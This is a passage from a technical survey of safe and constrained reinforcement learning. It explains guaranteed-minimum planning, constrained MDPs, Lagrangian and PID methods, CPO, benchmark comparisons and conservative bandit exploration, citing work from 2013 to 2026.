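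To choose among the allowed actions, Chatterjee and colleagues adapted POMCP, a planning method that simulates many possible futures before each move and picks the action with the best average result. Their version, G-POMCP, records R and the set of possible states for every simulated history, and it takes only allowed actions, both in simulation and in reality. Its averages depend on the accuracy of the probabilities in its model and the number of simulations it has time to run, so it may choose poorly among the allowed actions. It still meets the minimum, because the test for allowed actions doesn't use those averages.

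In experiments on the mining robot, G-POMCP's average return was about 44.7 with a minimum of 0, about 36 with minimums from 1 to 12, and 25 with minimums above 12.5. These averages were close to the exact values. In RockSample, a standard test problem, the average return stayed at about 15.7 for minimums from 0 to 6 and dropped to 11.3 for minimums above 6.5. In Hallway, where a robot finds its way through a maze with traps, the average return declined steadily from about 7,137 with a minimum of 0 to 6,161 with a minimum of 5,150.

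In RockSample, guaranteeing a minimum of 6 did not lower the average return, but in Hallway, guaranteeing 5,150 lowered it by 14%. An expert can hardly guess this effect in advance, and would benefit from seeing a curve of average return against the guaranteed minimum before choosing the minimum.

Preparing the worst-case values took two seconds for a Hallway problem with 2,039 states and about three minutes for a RockSample problem with 10,207 states. Each decision then took about a second, which is fast enough for warehouse work but too slow for flying a helicopter.

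### Beyond the worst case

Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) introduced the idea of combining a guarantee with a good average in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*. Earlier theory treated the environment either as an adversary, which gives guarantees but often poor results under ordinary conditions, or as random, which gives good averages but no guarantees. Bruyère and colleagues called the combination "beyond worst-case synthesis". Synthesis means automatically constructing a strategy from a description of what it must achieve.

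Their example is a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes. The car is fastest, at 33 minutes on average, but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. The bicycle is safe and averages 45 minutes. Trying the train first, then going home for the bicycle after three delays in a row, takes about 37 minutes on average and never more than 58. Like the robot, the commuter has to remember how much time has passed, since the right choice at the station depends on the number of delays so far.

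In their model, the adversary can also make moves to which the random model gives a probability of zero, so an expert can declare an event possible without estimating how likely it is. For journeys like the commuter's, it is easy to find the strategy with the best worst case or the one with the best average. But combining the two goals is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in all cases.

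"In every run" is also slightly stricter than "with probability one". Suppose the expert sets no deadline and asks only that the robot eventually mines the ore. Repeating safe mining without limit succeeds with probability one, but in one conceivable run every attempt fails. To succeed in every run, the robot must switch to the sensor after a limited number of failures. Each extra attempt allowed before the switch raises the average, from 35 to 37 to 37.4 and on towards 37.5, so there is no best policy.

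Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, study this effect in problems that include both chance and an opponent. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, they prove that for one broad class of requirements, it is harder to decide whether any finite-memory strategy attains the optimum than whether one can meet a stated target. For these requirements, an expert who sets a numerical target therefore poses an easier decision problem than one who asks for the best possible result.

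A minimum on the whole run also doesn't control when the good results come. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) gives the example of a power plant that must supply 10 megawatts on average. The plant could supply 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23, but a hospital needs a steadier supply. Gaba and Guha therefore require that the average, measured from any point in time, reach the minimum within a stretch of limited length, called a window. If the expert fixes the maximum length of the window, the best strategy with this guarantee is no harder to compute, in terms of broad complexity classes, than the best strategy without it. The strategy also has to switch plans at most once, from pursuing a high average to securing the minimum.

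The window requirement is less useful during learning because it exempts any finite start-up period, which is when a learning agent does most of its exploring. Minimums on long-run averages have the same limitation, because no finite number of bad days changes an average over an infinite future. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the theory to a pair of levels, one that every run must reach and one that the system must reach with probability one.

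### Tolerating a few failures

Some experts would accept a minimum that holds in, say, 96 runs out of 100, which can raise the robot's average result. With a minimum of 25 in every run, the robot has to sense first and averages 25. If it may fall short in 4% of runs, it can try safe mining once and, if that fails, bet on type 1. This strategy averages 39 and falls short only if the safe attempt fails and the ore is of type 2, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the robot may fall short in 10% of runs, it can bet on type 1 at once and average 45, as if there were no minimum, but under both strategies the runs that fall short earn nothing.

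In 2018, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues published RAMCP, the first algorithm for this version of the problem. During a run, it tracks the amount still to be earned and the risk still permitted. Before each move, it simulates many futures and collects the histories that reach the minimum. Its upper bound on the risk the agent must take starts at 1 and falls as the simulations find more of these histories. RAMCP then uses the histories to build and solve a constrained decision problem. The solution gives a probability for each possible next action and divides the permitted risk among the outcomes that could follow. The agent then continues with the share assigned to the outcome that occurs.

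If the search runs out of time before the bound reaches the permitted level, RAMCP switches to the least risky action it has found and can report that it has done so. The probability of falling short is then at most the bound from the first search. For example, if the expert permits 10% but the first search lowers the bound only to 30%, the guarantee is that the probability of falling short is at most 30%.

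Policies that randomised between actions had much higher average results than policies that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. In a Hallway problem with 67,584 states and a permitted risk of 41%, the randomised policies averaged about 1,167 and the others 645. In a smaller Hallway problem with a permitted risk of 30%, the averages were 696 and 107.

RAMCP tolerates some failures, so its guarantee, unlike G-POMCP's, depends on the probabilities in its model being right. If the model puts type 2 at 10% of the ore when the true share is 30%, the robot will break its risk limit without any sign that something is wrong.

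### Learning without losing the guarantee

So far the agent has planned with a known model. A learning agent doesn't have such a model, but it needs only part of one to guarantee the minimum in every run. The robot has to know that safe mining never damages the ore, that the sensor is accurate, and what each action can earn. It doesn't have to know that safe mining works 60% of the time or that type 1 is nine times as common as type 2. It can learn these probabilities from experience while taking only allowed actions, and still meet the minimum from the first run.

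Omitting an outcome that can happen from the list of possible outcomes voids the guarantee. Including one that can't happen is a less serious mistake, but it makes the agent more cautious than necessary, and the agent may never gather the evidence that would show this. Suppose the sensor misreads the ore once in a million times. A complete list has to include this misreading. Every route to the ore can then fail, so the highest minimum that any policy can guarantee falls from 25 to 0. An expert would probably leave the misreading out and still call the result a guarantee. That is defensible at one in a million, but the guarantee then no longer covers every run and depends on the expert's judgement about which risks to ignore.

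*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) analyses an agent that knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and that discovers the rewards as it goes. The constraint is a rule about which states must keep recurring, for example that a robot must keep returning to its charger. In one example, action a satisfies the rule and action b may earn more. The agent tries each action many times. If b looks better, the agent then repeats a cycle of many b's followed by one a, which satisfies the rule while giving up almost no reward.

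If the agent can always get back to where it was, it can provably keep the rule in every run and also, with a probability as near to 1 as desired, earn a long-run average as near to the best as desired. This requires a memory that grows without limit. With a finite memory, the agent can keep the rule only with probability 1, rather than in every run. The proof also assumes a known lower limit on the probability of any possible transition, because the rarer a transition may be, the more precisely the agent has to estimate its probability.

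Křetínský and colleagues point out that when the constraint is simply to avoid certain states, the problem can be solved in two separate steps, first removing every action that could lead to such a state and then running ordinary reinforcement learning on what remains. The allowed-action rule lets a minimum return be handled in the same two steps, once the agent keeps track of R. But this agent has to know beforehand the lowest reward each action can give, whereas Křetínský and colleagues' agent can discover the rewards as it goes because its rule concerns only states.

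*Safe Learning for Near Optimal Scheduling* (2020) applies the same approach to a computer that must finish some tasks by strict deadlines and should finish others on time if possible. The computer follows a schedule that is certain to meet the strict deadlines while it records how long tasks take and how often they arrive. It uses these records to build a model, then uses the model to find a schedule that misses few of the other deadlines. For some sets of tasks, however, the safe schedules don't provide enough observations to make learning both safe and efficient.

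### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Many problems are too large for a list of possible transitions or a table of worst-case values. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) keeps one part of the approach, the running total. It sets a limit on total cost, called the safety budget, and adds the remaining budget to the state. This converts the limit on total cost into a limit at each step. The remaining budget is updated in the same way as R, but it tracks the cost still allowed rather than the amount still to be earned. While it is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once it is negative, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step. Only the environment changes, so any standard learning algorithm can run on it unaltered. The extra number also doesn't give the agent more to learn about the world, because it changes by a known formula, as Yu, Bae and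 Lee (2026) observe of a similar design in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*.

With an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, any optimal policy with a finite cost stays within the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty must be a large finite number, which only approximates this. Sootla and colleagues added the budget to three standard algorithms on a pendulum swing-up task, and the trained policies stayed within it in every test run. Algorithms that limit only the average cost exceeded it in some runs. In Safety Gym, which is harder, a few runs went over budget even with the new method. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that went over budget, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again, probably because such large penalties destabilise training.

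With the penalty kept but the remaining budget hidden from the agent, the double-pendulum policy left much of the budget unused and did its task considerably worse. An agent that can't see how much it has used must act as if little remains. Showing it the budget also lets an expert change the limit after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets. Researchers have begun to do the same with language models. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that read their remaining budget in the text they receive at each turn.

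Unlike G-POMCP, which removes an action before the agent can try it, Sauté RL lets the agent exceed its safety budget and then penalises it. Sootla and colleagues say that their method doesn't address violations during training. In a second paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) try to reduce these violations by starting with a very tight budget and loosening it towards the real one as long as costs stay low. Their experiments suggest that this makes training safer but, much like García and Fernández, they consider it nearly impossible for an agent without a model to avoid all violations.

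Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, again limit the agent to allowed actions. Their agent learns from recorded data, without exploring, and estimates the lowest average cost it could still achieve after each action. An action is allowed if this estimate fits within the remaining budget. If nothing is random and the estimates are right, every run stays within the budget. With randomness, a run can exceed the budget even if the estimates are right. Suppose the agent has 1 left in its budget, and an action is equally likely to lead to a state from which the rest of the run costs 0 or one from which it costs 2. The average is 1, so the action is allowed, but half the time the run exceeds the budget.

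Brahmanage and Kumar deal with this by adjusting the remaining budget to the state the agent happens to reach. In the example, the budget becomes 2 in the high-cost state and 0 in the low-cost one. The agent then always has an allowed action, and they prove that the cost stays within the original limit on average. On three groups of standard tasks, 38 in all, the average cost was between 57% and 81% of the limit. But half the runs in the example still incur twice the original budget, which the worst-case rule would have prevented by forbidding the action.

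## Minimums that hold on average

An expert who sets a minimum average accepts bad runs as long as good ones make up for them. The agent then faces a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. This is a Markov decision process with at least one extra quantity besides the reward, and a limit on the expected total of each. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, write the limits as floors, which suits an expert's minimum:

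maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …] ≥ V

Here r is the reward, g is the result the expert cares about (such as the number of customers served), and V is the minimum.

### The best policy as a linear programme

If the problem is small and the probabilities are known, one can find the best policy by working out how often the agent should take each action in each state. Let p(s, a) be the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The average reward per step is then a weighted sum of the rewards, and the average of g is a weighted sum too. This makes the problem a linear programme:

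maximise Σ p(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ p(s, a) = (1 − γ) ι(s) + γ Σ p(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s

Σ p(s, a) g(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ) V

p(s, a) ≥ 0

In the first condition, ι(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. Under this condition, the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. The second condition is the expert's minimum, and the factor 1 − γ turns a discounted total into an average per step. In the resulting policy, the probability of action a in state s is p(s, a) divided by the total of p over all actions in s.

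For the warehouse, with a minimum on the average number of customers served, the linear programme has 231 unknowns, 21 balance equations and one minimum. If a linear programme with 22 such conditions has a solution, it has a best solution with at most 22 non-zero values. If runs can start at any of the 21 stock levels, each level needs at least one non-zero value, so at most one level can have two. There is therefore a best policy that fixes the order at every stock level except perhaps one, where it chooses at random between two orders.

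### A minimum that forbids no action

A problem with one state and one choice per run shows why randomising helps. Action X gives a reward of 10 and an output of 0, while action Y gives a reward of 4 and an output of 8. The expert wants an average output of at least 6.

If the agent chooses Y with probability q, the average output is 8q and the average reward is 10 − 6q. The minimum requires q to be at least 0.75, and the reward falls as q rises, so the best policy chooses Y with probability 0.75 and earns 5.5 on average. An agent that must always make the same choice has to choose Y and earns 4.

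The best policy satisfies the constraint even though a quarter of its runs produce nothing. The constraint only limits how often the agent may choose X. Making X worse lowers this limit, but never to zero. If X destroyed 1,000 units instead of producing nothing, the agent could still choose it about once in 500 runs. The constraint rules out X completely only if the required average is so high that the agent must choose Y every time.

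A minimum that only has to hold on average leaves a lot of room for exploration. If the agent normally chooses Y but picks one of the two actions at random with probability ε, it chooses X with probability ε/2 overall, so ε can be as high as 0.5. If every run had to produce at least 6, ε would have to be zero.

When a run contains many choices, the spread of results also depends on when the agent randomises. Suppose a run has 100 choices between X and Y, and the expert wants an average output of 600 per run. An agent that randomises at every choice will produce between 500 and 700 in more than 99% of runs. It could instead pick one action at the start of each run and stick to it, producing 800 in three runs out of four and nothing in the rest. Both policies average 600, so both satisfy the constraint. An expert who cares about the difference needs another constraint, such as one on the output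 of each run.

### Why the price swings

A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities that the linear programme needs, and a robot has far too many states to list. Most learning algorithms for CMDPs therefore put a price λ on the constrained quantity and adjust the price as they go. These are called Lagrangian methods, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, the agent maximises reward + λ × output, and the price then changes by the rule

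λ ← max(0, λ + K (6 − output))

where K sets how fast it moves. The price rises when output is too low and falls when output is more than enough.

X scores 10 whatever λ is, and Y scores 4 + 8λ, so the two are equal when λ is 0.75. The agent prefers only X when λ is just below 0.75, and only Y when it is just above. As in the earlier example with the left and right states, no fixed λ makes the agent prefer the right mixture to all others.

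With K = 0.05 and a starting price of 0, an agent that always takes the higher-scoring action behaves as follows.

| Round | Price | Choice | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | X | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | X | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | X | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Y | 8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Y | 8 |
| 6 | 0.7 | X | 0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | Y | 8 |
| 8 | 0.9 | Y | 8 |
| 9 | 0.8 | Y | 8 |
| 10 | 0.7 | X | 0 |

Rounds 7 to 10 then repeat forever. In each round, the agent's policy either produces nothing or earns 1.5 less than the best permitted policy. A smaller K makes the start worse. With K at 0.005, the agent would produce nothing for about the first 25 rounds.

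Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the Lagrange multiplier also jumps between its two extremes if one holds the policy fixed and solves for the multiplier exactly. They call this "bang-bang" behaviour. Ordinary Lagrangian methods instead change the multiplier in small steps, as in the table.

Neural-network policies usually change gradually, so they don't flip between two actions like this, but they still overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the problem to the update rule, which makes the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the cost penalty) a running sum of past violations. When an agent's average cost climbs above its limit, the multiplier rises until the cost gets back down to the limit. The multiplier is therefore at its peak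 just as the agent becomes compliant, so the agent keeps reducing its cost and becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit. By then it is too low to hold the cost there, and the cycle repeats.

Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume that the Lagrange multiplier, which weights the penalty, changes more slowly than the policy. As Stooke and colleagues observe, this means the agent may try many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

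### Damping and averaging

Engineers have long dealt with similar oscillations in thermostats and motors. Their standard tool is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, and Stooke and colleagues use one to set the price:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Δ is the amount by which the cost now exceeds its limit, I is the running sum of past excesses, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The ordinary Lagrangian method uses only I. The Δ term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as a violation starts and stops adding to it when the violation ends. The D term raises the multiplier while the cost is still below the limit but climbing towards it.

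They tested this on Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot that has to press buttons while avoiding hazards. With cost limits from 50 to 200 per run, the proportional term damped the oscillations, and with a limit of 200 the derivative term removed the initial overshoot. On another Doggo task, making the integral term much faster also stopped the oscillations but lowered the reward. A closer look at the button task suggested that the reward fell because the penalty weight swung between extremes from one update to the next, leaving the robot little chance to learn the task.

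PID control has three settings to tune instead of one. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied only the derivative setting on a task in which a car pushes a box, and the average cost ranged from 35 to 121. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem of methods with a single Lagrange multiplier. It mentions another remedy, adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

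Damping can hold the Lagrange multiplier near 0.75 in the X/Y problem, but an agent that always takes the higher-scoring action will still never choose a mixture. Averaging over rounds solves this. With K = 0.05, the agent has chosen Y 73 times after 100 rounds, for an average output of 5.84, and 748 times after 1,000 rounds, for an average of 5.98. Although none of its past policies is good on its own, an agent that stores them all and picks one at random for each new run comes very close to the best permitted policy.

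Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, turn this into a general method. They treat the problem as a game in which one player sets weights on the requirements and the other responds with the best policy for those weights, which any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can find approximately. If the responses are exact and some policy meets the target, the average policy misses the target by at most the first player's regret divided by the number of rounds, T. With a standard way of adjusting the weights, the regret grows like √T, so the miss shrinks like 1/√T.

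The method works for any convex set of acceptable averages, which means that every mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable. "At least 6" meets this condition, but "either 0 or at least 6" does not. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to keep its route short, rarely hit a rock and visit the squares fairly evenly. One can also maximise a reward by setting a minimum for it and searching for the highest minimum the agent can meet.

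Averaging improves the final policy but not the runs during learning. In the X/Y problem, more than a quarter of the policies the agent tries while learning produce nothing.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to meet the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, works out a new price at each update instead of carrying one over. Each update goes as follows:

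1. Run the current policy π and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the cost advantage A_C(s, a) of each action, which is how much more the rest of the run would cost after that action than under the policy's usual behaviour in state s. Do the same for the reward.
3. Predict the cost of any candidate policy as J_C(π) + A/(1 − γ). J_C(π) is the current policy's expected cost, and A is the average cost advantage when the states come from the current policy and the actions from the candidate.
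4. Consider only candidates in the trust region, whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by no more than a set amount δ on average. Among those with a predicted cost within the limit d, choose the one with the highest predicted reward.
5. If no candidate in the trust region has a predicted cost within the limit, take a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.

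The prediction in step 3 assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one, which lets CPO judge a candidate without running it. The X/Y problem has only one state, so the prediction is exact if the estimates are right. An agent that started by nearly always choosing Y would shift towards X in small steps and stop when it chose Y three times in four. But a robot that learns to run slightly faster may reach places where it has never been, and the prediction doesn't account for what happens there. The trust region keeps this error small by holding the new policy close to the old one.

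Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a single update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The formula permits large violations. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε, so the new policy's expected cost could exceed the limit by 140 even if ε is only 0.1. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps every policy within the limit if the first one complies, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

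The practical version of CPO can exceed even the looser bound, because the proof assumes an exact solution to the problem in step 4. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error. The algorithm estimates costs from a limited number of runs, it replaces the objective and constraints with simpler formulas that are accurate only for small changes, and it only approximately inverts a matrix with as many rows as the neural network has parameters. Their method, FOCOPS, avoids the last two by working out the ideal update and then training the network to imitate it. The bound also doesn't cover a policy that already violates the limit so badly that CPO needs a recovery step.

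Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin for these errors. They increase the cost of each step by the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon afterwards, and constrain this larger cost instead.

The experiments tested CPO on five combinations of robots and tasks. In one task, the robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe area. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations, and almost exactly at it with the simplest robot. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. With a four-legged robot on the circle task, it roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run at around update 350. The cost then rose faster than the method could increase the penalty weight. With the simplest robot, a starting penalty weight of 1,000 prevented violations but could reduce the reward substantially.

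### Violations at the end of training

Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a shared set of tasks for measuring safety during training. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration and reported the first results on these tasks. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO in that comparison, even though CPO's lead author had helped run it.

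*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated and extended these tasks and compared 16 algorithms. The table covers four of the algorithms on 20 navigation tasks, in which robots must avoid obstacles, and six velocity tasks, in which they must stay below a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty with a learned weight to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. For each algorithm, the table shows the number of tasks on which the trained policy's average cost exceeded the limit of 25 per run.

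| Method | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 20) | Highest navigation cost, as a multiple of the limit | Velocity tasks over the limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 2.56 | 1 |
| PID Lagrangian | 11 | 2.87 | 0 |
| CPO | 12 | 4.01 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 13 | 4.49 | 1 |

Unconstrained PPO exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks, with a cost up to 38 times the limit, so all four methods made behaviour much safer. But three of them still failed on more than half of the navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian did better, partly because it did little of the task. On the five button-pressing tasks, it never earned more than 22% of the unconstrained reward.

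The velocity results look better, but they are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a real conflict between reward and safety. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that changing the cost limit makes little difference to the reward on most of these tasks, so an agent can comply on them while giving up almost no reward.

The limit of 25 is a convention, and no expert chose it. *SGPC* (2026) also tests limits of 15 and 5, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a limit of zero. If costs can't be negative, they average zero only when the cost is zero with probability one, so under a limit of zero a good run can no longer make up for a bad one.

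Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues made a larger comparison in *CRAX* (2026). They trained seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO, but not CPO, in 24 settings (eight tasks at three levels of difficulty), again with a cost limit of 25. Each training run lasted 500 million steps, and they repeated each one ten times with different random starting points.

| Method | Settings within the limit (of 24) | Settings with the highest reward within the limit (of 24) |
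|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 19 | 1 |
| P3O, which raises a penalty after violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO, which improves reward when within the limit and cuts cost otherwise | 14 | 3 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 6 | 1 |
| PPO without a constraint | 3 | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian was again the most compliant and again earned low rewards. Tomilin and colleagues found that Sauté RL behaved much like unconstrained PPO on most tasks, which is surprising because Sauté RL had kept every test run within budget on the pendulum task in its original paper.

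The rankings depend partly on settings unrelated to safety. Changing one general PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the 95% confidence range extended about 40% either side of the average score with three repetitions, and about 22% with five. Small differences between methods in older studies with only a few repetitions may therefore be noise.

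For an expert choosing a minimum, the test of different cost limits may be more useful than the rankings. Lowering PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it to 35 increased it. The linear programme predicts this pattern for the best permitted policy. As a limit tightens, each further unit of safety reduces reward by at least as much as the last, because the agent first complies in the ways that give up the least reward.

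### Violations during training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four methods exceeded the limit while learning, averaging the excess over all of training at the lowest difficulty. Periods below the limit count as zero, so later caution can't offset earlier violations. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the older measure from Safety Gym, total cost divided by the number of training steps, which does let later caution offset earlier violations.

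On a task where a humanoid robot must stay below a speed limit, all four methods complied at the end, but only FOCOPS had complied throughout. P3O exceeded the limit of 25 on that task by more than 25 on average. It also had the largest excess on all but one of the other tasks where violations occurred, although it achieved the highest reward in the most settings and learned fastest on average. PID control violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded it, which supports Stooke and colleagues' case for damping. On two navigation tasks, all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably, because the agent first had to find out which behaviour was unsafe.

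On two other tasks, no method exceeded the limit at any point, but even unconstrained PPO ended within the limit on those tasks. The comparison therefore does not show these methods learning without violations on a task where the constraint clearly mattered for all of them. Algorithms proven to avoid violations during learning rely on stronger assumptions.

Even perfect compliance can involve a great deal of harm. Stooke and colleagues trained Doggo on the button task for 40 million steps, or 40,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. With a cost limit of 200 per run, a robot whose policies always complied could still accumulate a total cost of 8 million during training, none of which would count as a violation.

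The average also hides how much the cost varies between runs. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues recorded costs during training on a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals. CPO's average cost was about 17, but one run in ten had a cost of at least 53, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 73. PID Lagrangian had a lower average, about 14, but its worst 1% of runs had costs of at least 83.

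## Minimums set by current practice

Some experts can't name a minimum acceptable result but already use a policy they find acceptable. The minimum can then be a share of what this baseline policy earns. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a fictional company that earns a little from every click on its website. The manager suspects that different content would earn more, but the company needs cash, so its total revenue must never be more than 10% below what the current content would have earned.

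### A budget for trials

The company faces a bandit problem, in which each run consists of a single choice and the agent sees only the reward of the action it chose. Wu and colleagues keep track of a budget:

Z = (μ₁ + … + μₙ) − (1 − α) n μ_b

Here μᵢ is the average reward of the action chosen in run i, μ_b is the average reward of the baseline action, and α is the share that the manager is willing to lose. The agent meets the minimum as long as Z never falls below zero.

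Suppose that the baseline earns 10 per run, the manager tolerates a loss of 10%, and the agent can be sure only that a new action earns at least 4 on average. Each baseline run earns 1 more than the required 9, and a trial may earn 5 less than the required 9. The agent must therefore follow the baseline five times before its first trial. With a tolerance of 5%, the requirement rises to 9.5. Each baseline run then earns only 0.5 more than required and a trial may earn 5.5 less, so the agent needs eleven baseline runs.

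Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, proposes the action whose confidence range has the highest upper end. It then calculates the budget using the lower ends of the ranges for the proposed action and all past choices. If the budget stays at zero or above, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the baseline action. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes the same two steps, an optimistic proposal and a pessimistic check, as the basis of earlier algorithms for this problem.

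Because the algorithm re-estimates the results of past choices using the latest data, a successful trial restores part of the budget it used. If the first trial raises the new action's lower end from 4 to 6, the agent counts both that trial and the next one as 6, and needs only one more baseline run before trying again. If it still counted the first trial as 4, it would need three more baseline runs. Once the lower end reaches 9, the agent can choose the new action any number of times.

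A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, follows the baseline until the budget can cover the worst losses an ordinary learner is likely to make, and then learns without restriction. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, its regret over n runs with K alternatives can grow like √(Kn)/(αμ_b), compared with √(Kn) + K/(αμ_b) for Conservative UCB. If the baseline earns 0.5 and the tolerance is 10%, BudgetFirst multiplies √(Kn) by 20, while Conservative UCB adds a fixed 20K, which becomes a smaller share of the regret as n grows.

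Wu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid an extra loss of about this size, even if it has to meet the minimum only in the last round. In their simulations, however, an algorithm with this looser requirement had lower regret, because it could explore early.

The guarantee covers the average rewards of the chosen actions, so the company could still fall more than 10% short after a run of bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the minimum to the rewards actually received, which suits fields such as health care and investment. It assumes that the baseline action gives a known, constant reward, so choosing it always adds to the budget.

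The manager has to choose α, which *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) describes as a willingness to take risks. That paper also allows the baseline action to vary between rounds, as a company's might between customers.

### When actions have later consequences

In the warehouse problem, a bad choice also affects later months, whereas in a bandit problem it affects only its own run. Never ordering looks excellent for a while because the agent sells the existing stock without paying for more. If the agent then returns to the baseline with an empty warehouse, it has to pay for a large order and sells nothing until the order arrives. Following the baseline can therefore reduce the budget here, although it always adds to the budget in a bandit problem. In other problems, an action that looks acceptable now could lead to states from which the baseline never recovers.

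This makes it harder to define "no worse than the baseline". In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) considered four quantities that could be required to reach at least 1 − α times their baseline value.

| Quantity | Decision and reason |
|---|---|
| Long-run average reward of each policy used | Rejected: a policy may earn much less than this during the short time the agent uses it |
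| Rewards actually received | Rejected: bad luck could put even the best policy below the minimum |
| Average total over every way the learning could have gone | Rejected: the agent sees only one learning history and can't estimate this average well |
| Average total for the sequence of policies actually used | Kept: the agent can check it against its data |

The definition they kept takes the sequence of policies as given and averages only over chance events in the environment. For an expert who needs actual revenue to stay above a minimum, it offers less protection than the name "conservative" might suggest.

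Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a safety check to UCRL2, a standard optimistic learner. It works in phases, each with a fixed policy:

1. Use all the data so far, including data from the baseline, to compute a confidence range for every reward and transition probability. These ranges define a set of plausible models.
2. Find the policy with the highest long-run average reward, or gain, in any plausible model. This is the proposal.
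3. Calculate the lowest gain that the proposal has in any plausible model.
4. Add up pessimistic estimates of what all the policies played so far have earned and what the proposal would earn in the coming phase. Count the baseline at its known gain.
5. If the total is at least 1 − α of what the baseline could have earned in the same time, play the proposal. Otherwise play the baseline.
6. End the phase when the agent has doubled its observations of some state and action, or when the phase is one step longer than the previous one.

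The agent needs the length limit in step 6 to carry out step 4, because otherwise it couldn't determine how long it might be stuck with a bad proposal.

The estimates also have to allow for a policy's starting state. Over T steps, a policy with gain g earns on average between Tg − s and Tg + s, where s measures how much the starting state can matter. In the inventory experiment below, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and an s of 0.651, so it earns between 55.8 and 57.2 on average in 100 steps. CUCRL2 uses the lower bound for the policies it has played and the upper bound for the baseline they have to match, so every new phase uses up some of the budget.

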